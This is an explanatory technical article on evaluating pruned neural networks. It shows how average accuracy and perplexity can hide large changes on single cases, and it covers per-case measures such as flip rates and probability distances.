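# Testing a pruned model for average error and for large changes on single cases

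## What pruning removes and what an average-error check measures

Pruning removes parts of a trained neural network. The smaller network can take less compute to run, and the people who prune it want it to do the same work as before. To check this, they usually compare the network's average score on the same test cases before and after pruning. Two networks can have the same average score and still give different answers on many of those cases, so this comparison doesn't show how much the pruning changed.

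A neural network computes its output through many simple arithmetic steps. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the result on, usually after applying a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones. The weights then stay fixed. Setting a weight to zero removes that input's contribution to the neuron. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) defines a pruning method as a rule that picks which weights to set to zero. Pruning can also remove whole neurons or layers.

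People most often prune a model to make it smaller. A language model with 175 billion weights takes up at least 320 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and needs at least five 80-gigabyte graphics processors to run (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023, *SparseGPT*). Smaller networks can also use less energy and answer faster. Some have to fit on a phone, where they can process the user's private data on the device itself (Boggust, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2024, *Compress and Compare*). Other researchers prune models to understand how they work. If a model still answers factual questions after losing a layer, the weights in that layer were not necessary for storing those facts. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) use pruning this way in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*. Interpretability researchers cut networks down much further, to small circuits that they hope to explain.

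### How a method chooses what to remove

Magnitude pruning, the oldest and simplest of the common methods, removes the weights closest to zero. It works well on small image classifiers, which usually lose little accuracy when half their weights are removed, but it works badly on large language models. Frantar and Alistarh found that magnitude pruning could remove about 10% of the weights in OPT-175B, an openly available model with 175 billion weights, without much loss of accuracy, but that accuracy collapsed when it removed more than 30%.

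A small weight can matter a great deal if its input is large. Take a neuron with weights 0.1 and 0.5 whose inputs are 100 and 1. Magnitude pruning removes the 0.1 and changes the neuron's output by 10, whereas removing the 0.5 would have changed it by only 0.5. Large language models do contain a few internal features about a hundred times larger than the rest, which is why Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, multiply the two quantities. Their method, Wanda, gives the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ the score

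$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j\|_2,$$

where $\|X_j\|_2$ is the square root of the summed squares of input $j$ over a set of calibration data (the sample of text that the method runs through the model to decide what to remove). For each output neuron, Wanda then deletes the lowest-scoring weights and leaves the others as they were.

SparseGPT, the method of Frantar and Alistarh, also changes the weights that stay. It treats each layer as a separate problem: find a set of weights to keep, and new values for them, such that the layer's output on the calibration data moves as little as possible. In symbols, it looks for a mask $M$ of zeros and ones and adjusted weights $\widehat{W}$ that make

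$$\|WX - (M \odot \widehat{W})X\|_2^2$$

small. An exact solution is out of reach for large layers, so the algorithm works through the weight matrix column by column. Whenever it deletes a weight, it adjusts weights further along the same row to compensate.

Removing whole layers is much cruder but works surprisingly well. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer adds its result to a running total that passes through the network, and many of the deeper layers add little. In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) score each layer by one minus the average cosine similarity between its input and output, then delete the layers with the lowest scores. Gromov and colleagues look for a block of consecutive layers whose input and output point in nearly the same direction, remove it and connect the layers on either side. They can then "heal" the model with a little further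 training. They could remove up to roughly half of Llama-2-70B's layers in this way before its scores on question-answering tests collapsed.

Wanda's norm, SparseGPT's squared error and the similarity scores for layers are all totals or averages over calibration data. A part of the network can therefore score as unimportant even though a few inputs depend on it heavily.

Many pruning procedures, especially for image classifiers, alternate between removal and retraining. *Lost in Pruning* (Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues, 2021) describes a cycle of pruning some weights or neurons, retraining until accuracy recovers, and repeating for as long as test accuracy holds. The average score therefore also determines when pruning stops. The paper distinguishes unstructured pruning, which deletes individual weights, from structured pruning, which deletes neurons or larger units. Structured pruning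 is often more practical, because the scattered zeros left by unstructured pruning bring little gain in speed on ordinary hardware.

Quantization and distillation also shrink a model, but they are distinct from pruning. Quantization keeps every weight but stores it at lower precision, for instance as an 8-bit integer instead of a 32-bit floating-point number. Distillation trains a different, usually smaller, set of weights to imitate the original model's outputs. Engineers often combine these techniques. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), for example, describes a Polish language model made by structured pruning followed by distillation. All three techniques are called "compression", and most researchers check them in the same way.

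### The usual check

1. Take a set of held-out data, that is, cases used neither to train the model nor to prune it.
2. Run the original model on every case and average its scores.
3. Do the same with the pruned model.
4. Subtract one average from the other. If the difference is small, call the damage negligible.

The score is usually one of three. Accuracy is the share of cases that the model gets right. Loss is finer, because it takes account of how much probability the model gave to the right answer: for a language model reading a text of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

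$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}),$$

the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is $e^{L}$. A model that spread its probability evenly over eight tokens at every step would have a perplexity of eight, and lower is better. All three measure average error, though accuracy runs in the opposite direction.

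After SparseGPT removed half the weights of OPT-175B, the model's perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia text fell from 8.35 to 8.21, and its mean accuracy over five tasks rose from 70.29% to 70.52%. Both changes are slight improvements. But the mean accuracy is an average of task averages, and its gain comes entirely from one task, LAMBADA, in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage. Accuracy rose by 2.88 points on LAMBADA, fell by between 0.44 and 0.70 points on three of the other tasks, and stayed the same on the fifth. Frantar and Alistarh call these task scores noisy.

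The measured damage from pruning depends on the test. When Men and colleagues removed about 27% of the weights of Llama2-7B by deleting layers, its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell only from 45.39 to 43.96. On XSum, which asks for one-sentence summaries of news articles, its score fell from 19.40 to 0.67. Checking only MMLU would have missed that the model could no longer summarise. Similarly, Gromov and colleagues found that their healed models stayed accurate on question answering until a large share of the layers had been removed, while loss on ordinary web text rose gradually with each removal and scores on reasoning tests fell with any pruning at all. More benchmarks would expose these failures, because such failures lower the average score on the affected task.

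Step 4 also doesn't define what counts as small. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed language model was equivalent to its original, taken from method papers, the descriptions that accompany quantized models, and vendors' documentation. None of the claimants declared a tolerance, the largest difference they would accept, before running the test. Singh does not call any of the claims false, but readers can't use the evidence published with them to check them against a standard.

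### The table behind the two averages

Suppose both models answer the same $n$ questions and each answer is either right or wrong. Every question then falls into one of four groups:

| | Pruned model right | Pruned model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model right** | both right ($a$) | right, then wrong ($b$) |
| **Original model wrong** | wrong, then right ($c$) | both wrong ($d$) |

The original model's accuracy is $(a+b)/n$ and the pruned model's is $(a+c)/n$, so the net change is $(c-b)/n$. The share of questions on which correctness flipped is $(b+c)/n$, and the share of harmful flips, from right to wrong, is $b/n$. The usual check reports only the difference $c-b$, without giving $b$ and $c$ separately.

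Singh gives real numbers for all four cells of the table. The example compares two quantized versions of one language model, Qwen2.5-7B, rather than a pruned model and its original, but the table works for any pair of models. The versions, made with the quantization methods GPTQ and AWQ, answered the same 1,000 school mathematics problems, and Singh repeated the comparison with five different samples of calibration data. GPTQ scored 74.28% and AWQ 73.70%, a gap of 0.58 points. Both versions were right in 65.16% of cases, both were wrong in 17.18%, only GPTQ was right in 9.12%, and only AWQ was right in 8.54%. Correctness therefore differed in 17.66% of cases, about thirty times the gap in accuracy. This ratio was the largest of the eight comparisons in the experiment, and the median was 12.7.

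The 17.66% can't be calculated from the two accuracies alone. With accuracies of 74.28% and 73.70%, the share of flipped problems could be anywhere from 0.58%, if every flip went in the same direction, to 52.02%, if the two models never got the same problem wrong. Filling in the table requires keeping both models' results for each question.

Even the full table may not show every changed answer. The last cell counts all questions that both models get wrong, including any where their wrong answers differ.

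### As good as the original, or the same as the original

Accuracy measures how often a model's answers are right. To check whether a pruned model still behaves like the original, one has to compare the two models with each other. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) call the first kind of measure a capability metric and the second a distance metric. When pruning changes an answer from wrong to right, it improves the model's capability score and also increases its distance from the original.

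Chee, Damle and colleagues (2021), in *Model Preserving Compression for Neural Networks*, show that a pruned model can match the original's accuracy and still classify some images differently. They used structured pruning to halve the computation needed by VGG16, an image classifier trained to sort small pictures into ten classes. The version pruned by magnitude and then retrained reached 93.56% accuracy, practically the same as the original, and its answers agreed with the original's on 93.15% of the test images. A full-sized VGG16 trained from scratch, with no information from the first, reached 93.60% accuracy and agreed with the original on 93.02% of the images, so by this measure the pruned network was hardly more similar to the original than a separately trained network was.

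Chee and colleagues blame the long retraining, which in their view had effectively produced a new classifier. Their method expresses each deleted neuron as a combination of the remaining neurons and passes the correction to the next layer, so it needs less retraining. Its accuracy was 93.31%, and its agreement with the original network was 97.29%. On accuracy alone, the magnitude-pruned network was slightly better, although the difference is smaller than the variation between repeated runs of Chee's method.

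A pruned model doesn't always need to give the same answers as the original. Someone who wants a good classifier and hasn't used the original can ignore the differences, and Dutta and colleagues concede that accuracy alone may be enough when the benchmark closely matches the job. But they also argue that most people who compress a model want a drop-in replacement, one that users won't notice. An unchanged accuracy score is weak evidence that a compressed model meets that goal.

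Software built around a model may need the model's outputs to stay exactly the same. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives the examples of stored outputs that a system reuses and regression tests, which compare a new version's outputs with the old version's. A changed answer breaks both, even if the new answer is better.

Changes in a model's behavior can also harm people who have learned what to expect from it. Boggust and colleagues describe an object detector whose outputs began to jitter after quantization. Its developers noticed only when they tried it on a device for a demonstration. In medicine or driving, finding such a problem that late would be more serious. Hooker and colleagues advise caution in using compressed networks in sensitive domains, and Liebenwein and colleagues advise against pruning at all where the inputs may shift unexpectedly.

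Evaluators perhaps have the most reason to care whether a pruned model behaves like the original, because they usually finish their work before the pruning starts. Suppose a laboratory tests a model on several thousand dangerous requests, finds that it refuses them, and then prunes it for release. The results carry over to the pruned model only if it also refuses such requests, and a steady MMLU score gives very little reason to think it does.

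## How large changes on single cases disappear from an average

Large changes on single cases can disappear from an average score because changes in opposite directions cancel out, and because a change that affects only a few cases becomes small when averaged over all of them. This can happen when comparing any two models, but pruning makes such hidden changes more likely because most pruning methods use the same kind of average to choose what to remove.

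### Cancellation

The net change in accuracy depends on the difference between the $b$ harmful flips and the $c$ beneficial ones (from wrong to right). The flip rate, which is the share of cases on which correctness changes, depends on their sum. With 300 harmful and 290 beneficial flips among 10,000 cases, the model gets 10 fewer cases right, so accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage point, but correctness changes on 590 cases, or 5.9%. With 3,000 harmful and 2,990 beneficial flips, accuracy would fall by the same amount.

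Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models*, removed a block of consecutive layers from Llama2-7B and were surprised to find that accuracy rose on some multiple-choice tests. To find out why, they counted the questions that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On Race-H, a set of 3,498 reading-comprehension questions, the pruned model incorrectly answered 305 questions that the original had got right and correctly answered 353 that the original had got wrong. Accuracy rose from 35.5% to 36.9%, but correctness changed on 18.8% of the questions.

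Flips between right and wrong answers often nearly cancel out because many of them occur on questions where the original model was nearly undecided. Llama2-7B answered each question by picking the option with the lowest perplexity, so Chen and colleagues measured how far apart the options' perplexities were. The spread was somewhat smaller on questions that flipped than on the others. When options are nearly tied, a small change to the model can switch its answer. The original model gets some of these questions right and others wrong, so the switches can go in both directions. Chen and colleagues suspect that many of the changes from wrong to right were lucky guesses.

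If each flip were equally likely to be harmful or beneficial, the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{b+c}$. For 590 flips that is about 24 cases, so a change in accuracy of 0.1 or even 0.24 points would be ordinary. On Race-H it is about 26 questions, and the gain of 48 is a little under twice that, so chance might explain the improvement. The number of flips grows in proportion to the size of the test, but the typical difference between the counts grows only with its square root, so a larger test makes the two accuracies look more alike even though the models' answers differ just as often. On a test of 100,000 cases with the same 5.9% flip rate, the typical change in accuracy would be about 0.08 points.

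Harmful and beneficial flips cancel less completely when pruning does general damage. On CHID, a test of Chinese idioms, Chen and colleagues counted 563 harmful flips and only 177 beneficial ones, and accuracy fell from 41.6% to 22.3%. That drop of 19.3 points is easy to notice, but it still understates the change, since correctness flipped on 37% of the questions.

Two models' accuracies limit the number of flips only loosely in Singh's example, but the limit depends on how high the accuracies are. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Illusion of Equivalency* that if two models both have accuracy $\alpha$, the share of cases that both get right can lie anywhere between $\max(0, 2\alpha - 1)$ and $\alpha$. They study quantization, but the proof applies to any two models. At 60% accuracy, the flip rate can be anywhere from 0% to 80%, and at 95% it can be at most 10%.

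Changes in loss can cancel in the same way, leaving average loss and perplexity unchanged. If pruning doubles the probability that a language model gives to the right token in one place and halves it in another, the first change lowers the summed loss by $\ln 2$ and the second raises it by $\ln 2$, so the average stays the same. Averaging the absolute value of each change prevents this.

### Dilution

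Taking absolute values doesn't prevent dilution, which can hide a change even when every flip is harmful. A drop of $d$ points in the accuracy of a group that makes up a share $w$ of the test cases lowers overall accuracy by $w \cdot d$ points. For example, suppose accuracy on a group of 50 among 10,000 cases falls from 90% to 30%. The model got 45 of these cases right before pruning and gets 15 right afterward. Those 30 harmful flips lower overall accuracy by 0.3 points.

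A group of 50 cases out of 10,000 can lower the average by at most half a point. Someone who had declared a tolerance of half a point could therefore accept a pruned model that got all 50 wrong. Gains on other cases can also cancel the 0.3-point drop. If the pruned model gets 30 more of the other 9,950 cases right than the original did, the two models have the same accuracy.

The flip rate is also an average over cases, so it dilutes the group's losses as much as accuracy does. If nothing else changes, the flip rate in this example is only 0.3%. Counting flips shows that 30 cases got worse, but not that they all belong to the same group. To see the group's accuracy fall from 90% to 30%, a tester has to think of scoring the group separately. The arithmetic works for any group, so experiments are needed to find which groups pruning harms most in practice.

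### Pruning criteria are averages too

In 1989 Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, set out to replace the assumption that small weights are unimportant weights. They defined the saliency of a weight as the change in the training error when that weight goes to zero. Deleting every weight in turn to measure this was too laborious even for their network, which read handwritten digits from postal codes and had about 2,600 adjustable weights. They estimated the effect from the shape of the error around the trained network instead. Let $E$ be the error averaged over the training set. Deleting the weight $w_k$ changes it by approximately

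$$\Delta E \approx -g_k w_k + \tfrac{1}{2} h_{kk} w_k^2,$$

where $g_k$ is the slope of the error as the weight varies and $h_{kk}$ is its curvature. Once training has converged, the network sits at a minimum of $E$ and the slope is zero, which leaves the saliency

$$s_k = \tfrac{1}{2} h_{kk} w_k^2.$$

Le Cun and colleagues then deleted the weights with the lowest saliencies, assuming that the effects of separate deletions added up. The predicted error agreed well with the measured error until they had deleted about 800 weights, roughly 30% of the total.

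At the minimum, the slope of the error is zero only on average. Unless the network fits every training case perfectly, each case $i$ has its own slope $g_k^{(i)}$, and deleting the weight changes the error on that case by about $-g_k^{(i)} w_k$. Suppose the training set has two cases, with slopes of 3 and −3, and the weight is 0.1. Deleting the weight lowers the error on the first case by 0.3 and raises it on the second by 0.3. The two slopes add up to zero, so these changes already cancel in the saliency, before the pruned network is tested.

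Later methods improved the estimate of the average. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, also took account of how the effects of different weights interact. They reported that magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage often remove the wrong weights, meaning weights whose removal increases the error more than necessary. SparseGPT applies their approach to one layer of a language model at a time. Sun and colleagues show that SparseGPT's score becomes the square of Wanda's score if the interactions and a small stabilising constant are left out. They describe Wanda as similar to Optimal Brain Damage applied to each neuron separately, with the neuron's output in place of the training error.

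The connection is easy to check. Let $x_{tj}$ be the value of input $j$ at position $t$ of the calibration data. Deleting the weight $W_{ij}$ changes the output of neuron $i$ at that position by $W_{ij}x_{tj}$, ignoring the sign. Squaring these changes and adding them up gives

$$\sum_t (W_{ij} x_{tj})^2 = W_{ij}^2 \, \|X_j\|_2^2 = S_{ij}^2,$$

where $S_{ij}$ is Wanda's score. Within a neuron, Wanda therefore removes the weights whose individual deletion would change the output least in total squared size. Squares are never negative, so opposite changes at different positions can't cancel in this sum. They can still be diluted: a large change at one position adds little to a total over many.

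Newer criteria still average. *Calibration-Preserving Pruning* (2026), for instance, adds a second score to an existing one such as Wanda's. For a weight $\theta_j$, the addition is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)} \left(\theta_j \frac{\partial s(x,y)}{\partial \theta_j}\right)^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of labelled examples and $s$ can be the loss on a single example. The expression in brackets is the estimated effect of the deletion on that example, and the method squares it before averaging. In the two-case example above, changes of −0.3 and +0.3 would each contribute 0.09 instead of cancelling. A weight that matters to one example in ten thousand still gets only a ten-thousandth of that example's effect.

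### A rare input with a large weight

A neuron with two inputs is enough to show how a good average choice can be a bad choice for one case. Let

$$f(x) = x_1 + 20\,x_2,$$

where $x_1$ varies from case to case with a root-mean-square size of 1 and an average of zero, and $x_2$ equals 1 in one case per 1,000 and 0 in all the others. The two inputs are independent. A pruning method has to delete one of the two weights.

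Deleting the weight on $x_2$ leaves 999 of 1,000 cases unchanged and causes an error of 20 on the remaining one. The mean absolute error is $20/1000 = 0.02$ and the mean squared error is $400/1000 = 0.4$. Deleting the weight on $x_1$ instead gives a mean squared error of 1.

Magnitude pruning compares 20 with 1, keeps $x_2$ and deletes $x_1$. Wanda's score, divided by the square root of the number of cases (which doesn't affect the ranking), is 1 for $x_1$ and

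$$20 \times \sqrt{1/1000} \approx 0.63$$

for $x_2$, so Wanda deletes $x_2$. By its own criterion this is the right decision, since 0.4 is less than 1. Adjusting the remaining weight afterwards, as SparseGPT does, wouldn't repair the damage here, because $x_1$ carries no information about whether $x_2$ is present.

By the same formula, if $x_2$ occurs in a share $p$ of cases, its mean squared effect is $400p$. Its weight would be kept once $p$ is above one in 400, because this effect then exceeds 1. An input that occurred in one case per million would need a weight of more than 1,000 for that weight to be kept.

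These scores assume that the calibration data contains $x_2$ at its true frequency. A sample of 128 independent cases has a probability of $0.999^{128}$, or 88%, of containing no instance of $x_2$, which gives it a score of zero. In the other 12% of samples, even one appearance raises its score to $20 \times \sqrt{1/128} \approx 1.77$, well above the score of $x_1$, and Wanda keeps it. The decision therefore depends on which cases are in the sample. More calibration data would reduce this dependence, but Wanda would then almost always delete $x_2$, because its score in a sample of 10,000 cases would almost always be close to 0.63.

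The figure of 128 comes from Sun and colleagues, who calibrate Wanda on that many sequences of web text. Each sequence contains many tokens, so the sample would almost certainly include a feature that occurs on one token in 1,000, but probably not a subject or style of document that occurs in one sequence in 1,000. Perplexity is a poor way to detect such omissions. When Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B, its perplexity was 7.27 with 16 calibration sequences and 7.26 with 2,048.

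The example shows that the criterion allows such a deletion, but not how often real networks contain an input like $x_2$. A network may spread a rare skill over many weights that it also uses for other things, and later layers may compensate for an error in an earlier one.

### What a different average would change

The choice between $x_1$ and $x_2$ depends on how the errors are averaged. For simplicity, suppose $x_1$ is always 1 or −1, so deleting it causes an error of 1 on every case.

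| Error measure | After deleting $x_1$ | After deleting $x_2$ | Cheaper to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 1 | 0.02 | $x_2$ |
| Mean squared error | 1 | 0.4 | $x_2$ |
| Mean absolute error over the worst 5% of cases | 1 | 0.4 | $x_2$ |
| Mean absolute error over the worst 1% of cases | 1 | 2 | $x_1$ |
| Largest absolute error | 1 | 20 | $x_1$ |

Squaring the errors gives one error of 20 the same weight as 400 errors of 1, which narrows the gap between the two deletions but doesn't reverse their order. Averaging over only the worst few per cent of cases gives the rare error even more weight, and reverses the order here when the average covers less than 2% of cases. The drawback is that a method that keeps $x_2$ has an error of 1 on every case.

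The mean of absolute changes limits how many cases can change a lot. If it is 0.02, at most one case in 1,000 can have changed by 20 or more, and the example reaches that limit exactly. A net change sets no such limit, because positive and negative changes may have cancelled. For safety-relevant cases, though, a limit of one in 1,000 may still be too high.

Sun and colleagues tried other ways of summarising an input in Wanda's score, including its largest absolute value, and found that the root of the summed squares tended to work better. But they judge pruned models by perplexity and mean accuracy, so their comparison is little evidence about rare cases. The same caution applies to *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (Kim, Takashiro and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method that temporarily prunes a reasoning model while it runs and chooses the active neurons afresh every 20 tokens. All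 requests processed together have to share one choice, so the method must combine their scores. It takes the maximum over the requests, so that a neuron important to one request keeps its high score even if it scores low on the others. Replacing the maximum with the mean changed accuracy by only 1.2 points on average across models, and each rule did better on some benchmarks. But average accuracy would barely change if the mean occasionally made a single request fail, which is what the maximum is meant to prevent.

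When each case is scored only as right or wrong, averaging over the worst cases adds no information. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) proves that a deterministic model with error rate $R$ has an error rate of $\min(1, R/\alpha)$ over the worst share $\alpha$ of cases. A model that gets 4% of cases wrong has an error rate of 40% on its worst tenth, and a model that gets 5% wrong has 50%, so the worst tenth ranks the two models as ordinary accuracy does. A score needs more than two values to distinguish a slight failure from a severe one.

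Accuracy also leaves out every change that doesn't affect correctness. Suppose the output $f(x)$ is used only to trigger an alarm above 30. Deleting $x_2$ then changes no decision, and accuracy stays the same despite the error of 20. If the alarm goes off above 10 and is right to do so, the pruned neuron misses every alarm, and accuracy falls by 0.1 point. When Le Cun and colleagues cut a whole layer out of a digit-reading network, the mean squared error rose tenfold on the training set and by 50% on the test set, but the network misread a smaller share of the test digits. They concluded that squared error wasn't the best objective for the task. To someone who wants the pruned network to reproduce the original's outputs, the tenfold rise may matter more than the improvement in accuracy.

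Another option is to average only over the cases in which a part of the network is active. For $x_2$ this gives an effect of 20 however rare it is. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, tested the idea on mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative sub-networks ("experts") and a router that sends each token to a few of them. They removed a quarter of the experts from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using general web text as calibration data, and compared several scores:

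- **Frequency** counts how many tokens the router sends to an expert. After pruning by this score, the model's average on multiple-choice tests barely moved, from 0.737 to 0.732, but its score on the coding test EvalPlus fell from 0.871 to zero.
- **Mean activation norm** averages the size of an expert's output over only the tokens that it receives. This version scored 0.868 on the coding test and 0.727 on multiple choice.

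The likely reason is that general web text contains little code, so experts used mainly for coding receive few tokens. When Liu and colleagues calibrated on coding data instead, the coding score after pruning by frequency was 0.862.

Pruning by the second score removed some experts that pruning by frequency would have kept, and kept others in their place. The model then scored 0.570 on creative writing, compared with 0.632 when pruned by frequency and 0.644 before pruning. With the second score, the coding score of a smaller model, OLMoE, still fell from 0.341 to 0.009. Removing a quarter of the experts may have left too little capacity for everything the model could do.

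None of these rules can protect $x_2$ if it never occurs in the calibration data. Its mean and largest value there are both zero, and there are no cases in which it is active to average over.

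## Measuring change case by case

Measures of single-case change compare the two models' outputs on each case. For case $i$, let $u_i$ be the original model's answer, $v_i$ the pruned model's answer and $y_i$ the correct answer. The simplest measures count how often these answers differ.

### Counting flips

An answer flip is a case on which the two models give different answers. Over $n$ cases, the answer flip rate is

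$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[u_i \neq v_i],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The measure is older than its use on pruned language models. Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, in *Launch and Iterate* (2016), called it churn and applied it to successive versions of a classifier. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) writes it in the form above, which works for any number of classes. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, used the share of cases on which a compressed model agrees with its original, and called this label loyalty. It equals one minus the answer flip rate.

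The formula doesn't contain $y_i$, so computing it doesn't require labelled test cases, and the test can be much larger. Suppose a change to a model affects 0.1% of cases. A labelled test set of 10,000 cases would contain about 10 affected cases, and Cormier and colleagues calculate that 9 of the 10 would have to be improvements for the result to be significant at the 5% level. A million unlabelled cases would contain about 1,000 flips, and 527 improvements would be enough. Only the flipped cases would need labels to count the improvements.

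The answer flip rate doesn't show which of the two answers is better. It also misses any shift in the model's confidence that doesn't change its first choice.

With labels, one can also count the $b$ harmful flips, from right to wrong, and the $c$ beneficial flips, from wrong to right. The correctness flip rate, $(b+c)/n$, doesn't count changes from one wrong answer to another. Dutta and colleagues leave these out on purpose. Two models rarely generate identical text, so on open-ended questions almost every pair of wrong answers would count as a flip, and on multiple-choice questions users may not care which wrong option the model picks. On three multiple-choice tests, including these changes would have raised their flip rates by 19% (HellaSwag), 41% (ARC) and 43% (MMLU). The difference between two wrong answers can matter, however. If a patient needs an ambulance, advice to see a doctor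 tomorrow is wrong, but advice to take a painkiller and wait is worse.

In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) called harmful flips "negative flips" and proposed a way to reduce them when updating an image classifier, by giving more weight in training to the examples the old model got right. The harmful flip rate, $b/n$, leaves out improvements, so it can't replace the net change. It also counts a trivial new mistake the same as a dangerous one.

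### Distances between probabilities

A classifier or language model usually assigns a probability to every possible answer before it picks one. Let $P_i(k)$ be the probability that the original model gives to answer $k$ on case $i$, and $Q_i(k)$ the probability that the pruned model gives to it. The total variation between them is

$$\mathrm{TV}_i = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |P_i(k)-Q_i(k)|.$$

It equals the amount of probability that has moved from some answers to others. It is 0 if the two models agree completely and 1 if they have no possible answer in common. The KL divergence is

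$$\mathrm{KL}_i = \sum_k P_i(k)\,\ln\frac{P_i(k)}{Q_i(k)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's distribution $P$ and the pruned model's distribution $Q$ has no upper limit, and it becomes infinite if the pruned model gives zero probability to an answer that had a nonzero probability in the original. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the result. To avoid both problems, Xu and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. They define a second measure, probability loyalty, as one minus the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

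These distances can be computed without labels, but they require the models' probabilities, which a tester who sees only finished answers doesn't have. A language model spreads its probability over a vocabulary of tokens. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), which tests quantized models, compares the full vocabulary, because merging tokens into groups can lower the total variation but never raise it. Merging only the less likely tokens usually lowers it very little. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio kept the 64 most likely tokens, merged the rest, and found that the full total variation was larger by a median of only 0.1%.

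Distances and flips can disagree completely about which of two changes is larger. Consider two questions with two possible answers each:

| Original model | Pruned model | Answer flips? | Total variation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.49, 0.51 | yes | 0.02 | 0.0008 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.80, 0.20 | no | 0.19 | 0.18 |

On the first question, each probability changes by 0.02, so half the sum of the two changes is also 0.02. The KL divergence is $0.51\ln(0.51/0.49)+0.49\ln(0.49/0.51)\approx 0.0008$. On the second, each probability changes by 0.19, and the KL divergence is $0.99\ln(0.99/0.80)+0.01\ln(0.01/0.20)\approx 0.18$, more than 200 times that of the first question.

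If a system always uses the model's most likely answer, pruning changes its answer to the first question but not to the second. But many systems draw answers at random according to the model's probabilities. If the second question is a dangerous request, and the unlikely answer is to comply, the pruned model complies one time in five instead of one time in a hundred. A count of flips, meaning cases where the most likely answer changes, would not include this case. A tester therefore needs to measure changes in probability as well as count flips.

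Xu and colleagues found a similar disagreement in real models. They compressed BERT, a language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Two versions quantized to 8 bits had almost the same label loyalty, 89.6% and 89.7%, but their probability loyalty was 80.8% and 88.2%. In another version, they pruned 45% of the attention heads (the parts that relate words to one another). Further training raised this version's accuracy from 80.9% to 83.2% and its label loyalty from 87.8% to 89.1%, but its probability loyalty stayed at 85.5%. When they trained the pruned model to imitate the original's probabilities instead, accuracy reached 84.2% and both kinds of loyalty reached about 93%.

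### Why some answers flip and others don't

The answer to the first question in the table flips so easily because the original model gave its top two choices nearly equal probabilities. The gap between them, called the decision margin, was only 0.02, compared with 0.98 on the second question.

Felicio proves how far the probabilities have to move to cross such a gap. For the answer to flip, the first choice has to lose probability or its challenger has to gain some, and together the loss and the gain must cover the margin $\delta_i$. Neither of them can exceed the total variation. So a flip requires

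$$\mathrm{TV}_i \geq \delta_i/2.$$

The second question couldn't flip without a total variation of at least 0.49, whereas 0.01 could be enough on the first.

The same reasoning limits the flip rate of a whole test. For any threshold $h$, all the cases with a margin below $h$ might flip, but any other case needs a total variation of at least $h/2$ to flip. If the mean total variation is $\mathrm{TV}$, at most a share $2\,\mathrm{TV}/h$ of cases can reach that. For example, if 5% of cases have margins below 0.2 and the mean total variation is 0.01, then at most $5\% + 10\% = 15\%$ of answers can flip. Real flip rates are usually much lower. In Felicio's data, the median ratio of flip rate to limit was 16%.

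Margins also help explain why harmful and beneficial flips so often balance. Models tend to be less certain when they are wrong, so their wrong answers change at a higher rate. This helps offset the fact that a wrong answer can change to another wrong one, whereas any change to a right answer is harmful. Dutta and colleagues measured an average margin of 0.758 on the MMLU questions that Llama2-70B's chat version answered correctly and 0.434 on those it got wrong. A 4-bit quantized version changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. With four options, a changed wrong answer has roughly a one-in-three chance of becoming right, and somewhat more in practice because the remaining options aren't equally likely.

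### How many flips a distance implies

Published reports on compressed models often give only a mean KL divergence, so it would be useful to know how many flips a given mean implies. Felicio measured both on 802 altered copies of 19 open language models, with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights, using five sets of text. Of the copies, 211 were pruned, by magnitude, Wanda, SparseGPT or layer removal. Most of the others were quantized, and 73 had random noise added to their weights. Felicio compared each copy's next-token predictions with the original model's at every position in the same text, so a case in this study is a single token rather than a whole question.

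The flip rate was close to the mean total variation. The ratio of flip rate to mean total variation had a median of 1.05 and lay between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies, so a mean total variation of 0.03 meant about three flips per 100 tokens. The two are close only when averaged over many positions with different margins. On the two questions in the table, the ratios are 50 and 0.

An idealised case shows where a ratio near one comes from. Suppose only two tokens compete, and measure the margin as $g=\ln(p_1/p_2)$, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Let pruning shift $g$ by $\Delta$, up as often as down, and let the margins be spread evenly, with a share $\rho$ of positions per unit of $g$. A shift flips a position if it points toward zero and is larger than the margin. Half of the shifts point that way, so the flip rate is

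$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,\mathrm{mean}|\Delta|.$$

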